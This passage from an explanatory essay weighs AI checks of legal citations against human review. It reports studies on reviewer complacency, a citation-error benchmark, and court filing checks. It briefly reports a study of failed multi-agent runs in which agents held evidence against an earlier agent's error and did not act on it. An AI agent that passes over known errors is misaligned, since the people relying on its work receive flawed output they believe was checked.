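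*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, explains why this is harder to fix between organisations. It separates deployments that one organisation controls, deployments in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Courts resemble the second kind. A law firm can limit its own agents but cannot slow down its opponents' agents, and only the court or lawmakers can limit what everyone files. The paper analyses possible failures and does not measure how often review fails.

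Reviewers can also become less careful when AI works well. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people rely on AI more with every satisfactory result, while serious failures are too rare to correct this. One of their remedies is to make reviewers explain important decisions in their own words. This could help with primed checks, such as physicians' reviews of AI prescriptions, but a tired reviewer could ask a chatbot to write the explanation.

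When AI agents pass work to one another, a later agent may not correct an earlier one's error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those (about 63% of all the runs) no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. An AI model classified the runs, and the sample contained only failures, so the study cannot show how often agents successfully correct one another. It suggests that an agent needs clear instructions about what to do when it finds a problem.

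### AI as an extra check

The case for AI checks is still strong. Boredom does not make software less thorough by the fortieth citation, and every firm in a chain can afford to run it. Most lawyers never looked up all of their opponents' citations, so AI would often add a check instead of replacing one done by a person.

Liu and colleagues tested how well systems could catch citation errors in 1,300 passages of legal text. The passages contained 4,499 citations, about a quarter of which were false or misleading. Most of the errors were deliberate changes to real appeal briefs from before 2022. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors. It was good at finding cases that did not exist and names that did not match the citation. It also caught 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers.

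The agent also found several citation errors in state supreme court briefs that lawyers wrote before language models were in use. Presumably the drafters, their opponents and the judges had either missed the errors or thought them too small to mention. This is the best evidence that AI can catch what people do not, although Liu and colleagues do not say that the errors affected any decision.

The system's drawback is that it raises many false alarms. Its overall score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. That share would probably be lower for real briefs, because far fewer than a quarter of their citations are false. A lawyer who must investigate three false alarms for every real error may start to ignore the warnings.

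The system also took an average of 15.3 steps to check each passage, and its results were worse when it could not access the necessary documents. Free public access to court decisions, with page numbers, would therefore improve the checks and help people without lawyers.

An AI check reduces escaped errors much more when it is added to a human check than when it replaces one. Suppose a clerk misses 20% of errors and an AI system misses 15.6%. Replacing the clerk with the system cuts escaped errors from 20 in 100 to 15.6, while using both cuts them to 3.1 if their misses are unrelated. The clerk may become less careful, as the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot did, but even if the clerk's miss rate doubles to 40%, only 6.2 errors in 100 escape. A manager who sees that the system misses fewer errors than the clerk could easily decide to remove the clerk and lose most of this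 gain.

A simple check may be most useful in the court's own filing system. The system could look up every citation when a filing arrives and return any filing that cites a case it cannot find, before the opponent or judge has spent time on it. The drafter would then have to make the correction. The check would need a good database but hardly any AI, and the court would have to let a person override it when a genuine case was missing from the database.

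A filing system that only looked up citations would not stop a lawyer from deleting an invented case and keeping the claim it was supposed to support. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, the court called that a cover-up, according to Vaquill. The penalties and fees came to $110,204, the largest amount for an American lawyer in the database. Such a system would have accepted the edited filing, so someone would still have had to check whether it stated the law correctly.
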